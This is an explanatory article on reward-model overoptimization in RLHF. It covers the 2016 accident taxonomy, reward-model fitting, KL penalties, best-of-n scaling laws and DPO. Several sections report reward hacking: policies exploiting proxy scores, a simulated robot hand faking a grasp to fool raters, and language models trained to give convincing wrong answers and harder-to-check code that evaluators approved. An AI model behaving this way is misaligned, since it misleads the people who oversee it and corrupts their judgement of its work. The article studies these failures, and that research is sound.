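# Machine-learning accidents with several causes at once: the case of reward-model overoptimization

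## The three roots of accidents, and how a reward model is trained and used

A machine-learning accident is unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from how people designed or trained a system. Reward-model overoptimization is an accident that can happen when developers want a system to do something only people can judge, such as writing a good summary. Asking people about every output during training would take far too long, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. They then train the system to score well on it. At first the outputs improve, but if training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while people like the outputs less and less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term "overoptimization" for this effect, in which too much optimization against a learned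 model hurts the objective that the model stood in for.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where in the making of a system things went wrong. The designers may have chosen the wrong objective, they may have had the right one but found it too expensive to evaluate often, or the learning itself may have gone wrong. Overoptimization fits all three descriptions. The system maximizes a score that differs from what the designers want, the score exists only because human judgement is expensive, and the score goes wrong on outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. It is odd that one failure fits all three descriptions if they are separate causes, but if they aren't, it is unclear what the classification sorts.

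### The 2016 taxonomy

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case where a designer had "a certain (perhaps informally specified) objective or task" in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The words in brackets allow for an intended objective that nobody has written down. They set privacy, security and fairness aside as different problems, then name three roots, or places where an accident can originate, and include a condition in the definition of each.

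A wrong objective is a formal objective whose maximization does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More data or a bigger model would not help, because the system already does what the objective rewards. The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, since nothing in the objective refers to vases. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it may close its eyes. If the designers notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper classes the vase case as "negative side effects" and the other two as "reward hacking". It connects the bleach case with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

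In costly evaluation, by contrast, the designers know the right objective, or at least have a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person. Someone could evaluate any single case correctly, but they can't do this often, and harm comes from "bad extrapolations from limited samples". The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would settle most doubts, but the robot can't ask about every object. The designers may also care how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, while training has to use something quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

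In faulty learning, the formal objective is correct, and the system would behave well if it had perfect beliefs. The accident comes from too little data, badly chosen data, or a model that cannot express what it needs to learn. A robot trying out mopping strategies might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap because it has never encountered a pet. The factory robot illustrates distribution shift, in which a system meets inputs that differ from its training data. Amodei and colleagues add that such a system may perform badly while wrongly estimating that its performance is good.

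These conditions can be applied as thought experiments. If the harm would remain even with unlimited data and perfect learning under the same stated objective, the objective was wrong. If the harm would disappear, the learning was faulty. The test for costly evaluation is whether the harm would disappear if the correct evaluation were free and the learner stayed the same.

On these definitions, an accident in a system with one learner and one objective can't be rooted in both a wrong objective and faulty learning, because faulty learning requires the objective to be right. But training with a reward model involves two learners, each with its own objective.

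### Training the reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, presents the version of RLHF described below as the standard framework for aligning large language models.

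The procedure starts with a language model that developers have trained on a large body of text and then tuned on examples written by people. For each prompt *x*, the model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs *y*. This distribution is called a policy, and the starting model's policy is called the reference policy.

Next, the developers sample several outputs for the same prompt and ask people which are better. They ask for comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labellers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built OpenAI's InstructGPT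 models in a similar way, on a much wider range of tasks. Their labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of noise or honest disagreement.

The developers then fit the reward model. They take a copy of the tuned language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next piece of text, and put in a layer that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect these numbers with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

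$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains this intuitively as moving the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

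The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every output's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and developers have to choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of 0.

Reward models can predict people's preferences quite well on ordinary outputs. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 70% accurate for other labellers, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. But a reward model gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything that people compared.

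### Optimizing the policy

In the last stage, the policy receives a prompt and writes an output, and the reward model scores it in place of a person. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards outputs with higher scores. The score that training increases is called the proxy reward. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage.

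Developers rarely maximize the proxy reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how strongly moving away from π_ref is penalized. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved. To compute it, we draw outputs from π, divide the probability that π gives each output by the probability that π_ref gives it, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, and average the results, which gives a value in nats. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If π always produces one output that π_ref would produce once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1000,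 or about 6.9 nats. Any change in behaviour raises the divergence above 0, whether it makes the outputs better or worse.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs from straying too far from those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it to reduce overoptimization. The penalty coefficient, β, strongly affects how far the policy ends up from the reference policy. When Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model, the one with β = 0.10 ended 3.8 nats from the reference policy, the one with β = 0.07 ended 9.4 nats away, and the one with β = 0.05 ended 19 nats away.

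Developers can then repeat the process, which is called iterated RLHF, by collecting comparisons on the new policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues, however, took most of their comparisons from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and only some from policies that had.

### Best-of-n sampling

A much simpler way to optimize against a reward model requires no further training, which is why experimenters like it. They draw *n* outputs from the reference policy for the same prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale has no effect. The policy never changes, so if larger values of *n* give worse outputs, the fault must lie in how the reward model ranks them.

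Best-of-n also moves the distribution of outputs away from the reference policy, by an amount that a short calculation gives. Let *u* be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a single random draw, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, its density is *n u*^(*n*−1), which piles up near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning outputs gives (if there are no ties)

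$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

So the best of 8 is 1.2 nats from the reference policy, the best of 64 is 3.2 nats away, and the best of 512 is 5.2 nats away. The required *n* grows quickly with distance, and Gao and colleagues went up to *n* = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats. The final reinforcement-learning policies of Stiennon and colleagues were at 14 and 18 nats. By the formula, best-of-n would need over three million draws per prompt to reach 14. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so these larger distances do not make it that much stronger as an optimizer. They advise against comparing the two methods on this measure.

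### Where the roots seem to enter

Costly evaluation seems to enter at the step where people compare outputs. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, but they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired labellers. The training set took thousands of hours of the labellers' time. After this step, training uses predictions of what a person would have chosen.

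The fit of the reward model is the natural place to look for faulty learning. Stiennon and colleagues say that their reward model has limited capacity and was trained on only a small amount of data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. These limitations are close to the causes the 2016 paper lists for this root. Optimization then moves the policy's outputs away from that range, which adds distribution shift.

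A wrong objective seems to enter at the optimization stage, where the formula uses *r*(*x*, *y*) in place of the human judgement that the designers care about. Even a policy that maximized the formula perfectly would be maximizing the reward model's score, including any errors left over from fitting the reward model. Those errors began as mistakes in learning, but they become part of the policy's objective because its training takes *r* as given.

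## Reward-model overoptimization and how it is measured

A policy trained against a flawed reward model can keep improving for a long time, because much of what raises the proxy reward also makes the outputs better. To find out when the improvement stops, experimenters need a second score, called the gold reward, which they treat as the truth and do not use to train the policy. It can come from human raters, but in most experiments it comes from another, larger reward model.

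### What counts as overoptimization

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. A gap between the two isn't enough. Suppose the proxy reward rises from 0 to 2 during training while the gold reward rises from 0 to 1. The proxy reward exaggerates the improvement, but the outputs still got better, so the developers have no reason to stop. If the proxy reward then rises from 2 to 3 while the gold reward falls from 1 to 0.7, the second stretch is overoptimization, even though the policy is still better than it was at the start. Some papers use the word more loosely, and Gao and colleagues sometimes measure "overoptimization" by the size of the gap, which can grow while the gold reward is still rising.

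Overoptimization also differs from ordinary overfitting. A model overfits when it scores well on its training examples but worse, by the same measure, on new examples of the same kind. We can detect this by holding back some examples from training. An overoptimized policy may earn just as much proxy reward on new prompts as on its training prompts while producing bad outputs on both, so we have to score the same outputs in a second way to detect the problem. Overoptimization can occur even in best-of-n sampling, which involves no policy training that could overfit.

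The reward model can overfit, and Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the score on a finite sample is the measure that became a target. But a reward model that has not overfitted can still reward a policy for bad outputs. Held-out comparisons usually cover the same range of outputs as the training comparisons, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that the model correctly scores the unusual outputs that optimization finds.

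### Early measurements with human raters

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments to measure overoptimization. They trained summarization policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the reference policy than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. They liked the lightly optimized policies better than the starting point, but with more optimization their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them.

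"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also reports results for best-of-n with ROUGE, an older automatic metric that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than it did with the paper's reward models. ROUGE wasn't trained on human comparisons, so overoptimization doesn't require a learned proxy. A metric that is mildly informative about ordinary outputs can also be useless for the outputs of a better policy. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policies trained with human feedback.

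The learned reward models also had weaknesses. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people chose it 76.4% of the time. A policy could exploit that difference by writing longer summaries.

Measuring a whole curve this way requires many points to fit a formula, and each point needs many comparisons because the differences between neighbouring policies are small.

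### Replacing the raters with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model and treating its scores as the truth. They sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way and held back 10% for validation. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-n and PPO. The main experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty.

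The gold model could score every output at every stage, so the team could plot both curves in full. They shifted the scores to give the starting policy an average of 0, so the gold reward measures improvement over that policy.

Unlike human labels, the labels from the gold reward model contained no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. Any error in a proxy must therefore come from the limited number of comparisons, the proxy's limited size, or its training.

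### The two curves

In both cases the gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written β in the literature.) When *d* is small, the α term dominates and the outputs improve. As *d* grows, the β term offsets more of that improvement.

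To find the peak for best-of-n, we set the slope to zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score itself. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, or 4 nats. At *d* = 4, or 16 nats, the outputs are no better than those of the starting policy. Under the formula, this point is at four times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients.

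For reinforcement learning, the same step gives

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1, \qquad R = \beta d$$

The decline after this peak is gentler. The gain disappears when log *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is *e*², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right very near *d* = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried a version with log(1 + *d*), which has a finite slope at that point, but it extrapolated much worse.

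The best evidence for the best-of-n formula comes from a prediction made in advance. The team chose the formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000. The distances follow from the formula for best-of-n given earlier:

$$n = 1{,}000: \quad \ln 1{,}000 - \tfrac{999}{1{,}000} \approx 6.91 - 1.00 = 5.9 \text{ nats}$$

$$n = 60{,}000: \quad \ln 60{,}000 - \tfrac{59{,}999}{60{,}000} \approx 11.00 - 1.00 = 10.0 \text{ nats}$$

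Taking sixty times as many samples raised *d* only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, but the curve's predictions held over that range. The reinforcement-learning formula had no comparable test. The team fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the complete runs when they chose its form.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of against *d*. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward.

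### What moves the peak

Larger reward models reduced overoptimization. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size of proxy, so larger proxies helped only by lowering β. By the formula above, a smaller β with the same α puts the peak further from the initial policy.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped less than collecting more. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655 (guessing gives 0.693). The gold scores after optimization differed in the same way. Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have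 since tried to address this with a law linking the number of comparisons to the useful KL divergence.

When the team compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is somewhat surprising, because a stronger policy could plausibly find the errors in a reward model sooner. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimization. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and today's policies are far more capable than either.

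The KL penalty is standardly used against overoptimization, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it increased only the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, with no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, and stopping early would have had the same effect on the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, the penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak.

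### Noise, distribution shift and the coefficients

Gao and colleagues' explanation for the shape of these curves starts from a 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides the effects covered by Goodhart's law into four types.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, that both are normally distributed, and that both average 0. If we pick an output with proxy reward *c*, its expected gold reward is

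$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, half of any proxy score is noise on average. Outputs with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold reward of 1, and those with a score of 4 average 2. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so this kind of noise slows improvement without causing overoptimization.

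Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that held in the training data breaks down outside it. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the reward model's training data. Optimization then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues mention that their other experiments had a real problem with very long answers where short ones would have been better.

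Causal Goodhart covers features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In these experiments, the effect of such features would look much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart would require the policy to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The team thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

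*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* connects two of these types to the coefficients. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold reward rises with *d*. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to *d*, and the paper attributes the gap between its slope and the lower α to noise. It attributes β, and with it most of the decline in gold reward, to failures outside the training distribution. The fall in β for larger reward models would then mean that larger models are more robust on unfamiliar outputs. In the terms of the 2016 taxonomy, both coefficients would reflect faulty learning.

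This reading is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The team never varied the noise and the distribution independently. The reading of α also depends on the slope of the proxy reward, for which they couldn't find a satisfactory formula. Noise can also produce a peak on its own if it isn't normally distributed. If a few outputs get enormous scores by accident, the very highest scores will mostly be accidents, and selecting for them will bring the expected gold reward back down towards the starting policy's average. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise outside their assumptions could explain the peak, although they think distribution shift is the main cause.

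### A prediction about repeated rounds

The two coefficients also matter for iterated RLHF. Suppose that developers cover a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a newly retrained reward model in each, and that each round starts the curve afresh with the same α and β. Each round then contributes

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

and adding up *k* of them gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

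Retraining over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gold reward and does not change the α term. Going from one round to two adds 0.69β*d*, and going from two to four adds the same amount. If the interpretation of the coefficients is right, new comparisons repair the damage from distribution shift but not from noise.

The formula depends on two strong assumptions, that the coefficients stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues inferred the second from how the divergence grew within single runs. Taken literally, the formula also puts the peak *k* times as far out and makes it *k* times as high, so with enough rounds the outputs could become as good as we like. Gao and colleagues accept that it must fail beyond some number of rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments in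 which retraining slowed overoptimization, but with smaller gains each time.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

This setup measures only the difference between two reward models, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Human labels can also differ from what people want. If they do, optimizing against the labels would do harm that the gold reward doesn't measure. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so a gold reward that reproduced their judgements perfectly would have gone up.

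An example from the paper's appendix shows how far a gold score can be from the truth. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With *n* = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", the standard answer, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From *n* = 100 to *n* = 1,000 it picked a confused answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, which is the kind of failure the paper is about. But with *n* = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people wouldn't have made that mistake, but the experiment doesn't count it as one because it treats the gold score as correct. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

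The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be correlated. If the proxies and the gold model tend to make the same errors, outputs that exploit those errors will score well on both, and the experiment will understate the problem. The human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected therefore still matter, because they show a decline without relying on a gold model, although they give much less evidence about where the peak lies or what moves it.

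### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Since 2023, many developers have trained policies directly on comparisons. The best-known such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. The policy itself defines an implicit reward, so DPO doesn't need a separate model to score outputs. This reward is high for outputs that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy.

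The gold reward also rises and then falls with direct alignment algorithms. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With weak penalties, performance was often best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

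The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well. The data support a rise and a fall, but aren't enough to tell which formula is right.

Similar overoptimization curves can have different causes. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model keeps scoring new outputs that its training may not have covered. In these experiments, the policy saw only a fixed dataset, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons do not constrain the policy enough. Suppose there are three possible outputs, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. DPO then requires only that the first two be equally likely. A policy that splits its probability between them satisfies this,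 but so does a policy that always produces the third output, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so training can move probability onto unseen outputs without worsening the fit to the data.

### Tests on current models

Several groups have used the same design with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-n up to *n* = 8,192, or about 8 nats. They analysed how high the gold reward peaked for each proxy, so their results are more informative about how much improvement the data can support than about how steeply the gold reward falls afterwards.

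*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a clearer case of decline. The task was creative writing, and the judges were language models that read two stories and write down which is better. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold model, and smaller judges were trained on its verdicts. Throughout training, the policy wrote pairs of new stories, a small judge picked one of each pair, and DPO updated the policy on those choices. Quality was measured by Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score, as in chess. In one run, with a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating based on the gold model's verdicts reached 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win about 15% of comparisons with the policy at its peak.

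Training had raised this judge's agreement with the gold model on held-out pairs of stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained against the untrained version of the judge still finished with a higher gold rating, 542, though its peak was lower. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size tested than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the lower peaks.

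These results are evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and data. Gao and colleagues had found only weak support for it themselves. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the policy. Developers therefore can't tell from a reward model's accuracy how far they can safely optimize against it.

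The new experiments have the same limitation as the earlier ones. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, but people wrote those stories, and Raychev and colleagues caution that this agreement doesn't establish that the judge is reliable on stories written by an optimized policy. Part of the fall from 803 to 501 could be due to the gold judge's error. When they repeated some comparisons with a different learned judge, the overall result was inconclusive.

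It is also unclear how general the decline is. The largest IPO model hardly declined, and *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way of training reward models, reports a best-of-n test on Qwen2.5 models in which the gold score rose steadily over the whole range. Both tests covered a limited range of KL divergence, so a peak could lie beyond it. Still, the measurements don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the decline is "a structural guarantee" for any policy trained on a simplified version of what people want.

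## Whether a learned reward model is a wrong objective

An overoptimized policy does what its training rewards, but whether its objective is to blame depends on what "the objective" means. People use the term for what the designers want, what evaluators approve, and what the reward model scores, and the 2016 definition of a wrong objective gives different answers depending on which is meant.

### Three things called the objective

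Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The "oracle reward" is what the designers want, such as a correct program. Determining it usually takes expert judges with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The "human reward" is what individual people approve in limited time. The "proxy human reward" is the automatic score that training increases, usually produced by a reward model.

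Suppose that someone asks a question about a long document, and that a policy can give three answers, with these made-up values:

| Output | What the designers want | What evaluators approve | What the reward model scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, plainly argued | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer with an invented quotation | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Jumble of quotations unlike anything people compared | 0 | 0 | 4 |

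A policy that maximizes the last column produces the jumble. If the developers repair the reward model so that it matches the evaluators, the policy switches to the invented quotation. The policy gives the correct answer only if the evaluators also stop accepting the quotation as real.

### Whose learning is perfect?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines an objective as wrong if maximizing it does harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Here there are two learners, the reward model and the policy trained against it, so whether the reward model is a wrong objective depends on which of them we assume to be perfect.

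Suppose first that the reward model stays fixed while the policy gets unlimited prompts and a perfect optimizer. The policy will settle on the jumble, which a weaker policy might never have found. Perfect learning therefore makes the outcome worse, so by this test the reward model is a wrong objective.

Now suppose that the reward model also learns perfectly, from unlimited comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores then satisfy

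$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the share of evaluators who choose *y*₁ over *y*₂. Nearly everyone rejects the jumble, so its score falls far below the others and the policy has no reason to produce it. By this test the objective was fine and the learning was faulty.

In the second thought experiment, the comparisons have to cover everything the policy might write, because even a billion comparisons between ordinary answers would leave the jumble's score undetermined. People's choices also have to fit the formula. If most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, however much data the developers collect.

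Whether the declines in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured were due to faulty learning or a wrong objective depends on the test we use. Their gold model supplied every label without noise, so a perfect proxy with unlimited, well-spread data would have ranked all outputs as the gold model did, and the gold reward would never have fallen. Every decline was therefore due to faulty learning if we idealize both the proxy and the policy, but to a wrong objective if we idealize only the policy.

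### Approval of what only looks good

No amount of data for the reward model will remove the invented quotation in the example above, because the evaluators prefer it. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, about an early system trained on human comparisons, describes how the simulated robot hand cited by Gao and colleagues fooled its evaluators. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. More judgements from the same camera angle would have made the reward model more certain to reward the trick. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the evaluators.

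*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this case as one where the robot tricked the reward model. That description misplaces the fault, because the robot tricked the people themselves.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same failure in language models. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could measure correctness and approval separately. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs for algorithmic problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

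The study used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models in three setups, two for question answering and one for programming. In the first, the reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments for answers. In the second, it was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. The programming setup had no learned reward model. Instead, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

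The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
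| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setup. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the first setup, evaluators did worse than chance.

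The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on them, compared with 540, and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its error was easy to find.

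Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is close to a direct test for a wrong objective, since changing the reward removed much of the harm.

### A dispute about the experiment

How far this result applies to ordinary RLHF is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that in the question-answering setups the reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88% of cases this was too little to determine the right answer, which would leave the policy able to do little except guess and sound convincing.

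The 2016 condition is hard to apply to a reward model that doesn't receive the passage. The same argument can be right about one passage and wrong about another, so without the passage the model can't learn to tell the two cases apart, even from infinite data. But the evaluators did have the passage, so the fault wasn't in what they approved. The nearest match in the 2016 paper is a model that cannot represent what it needs to learn, which is a kind of faulty learning.

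Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, which this last run doesn't support. The missing text seems to explain why the policy didn't improve, but the decline must also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

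The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. In the programming setup, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe fault. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only whether this experiment shows it happening under normal conditions.

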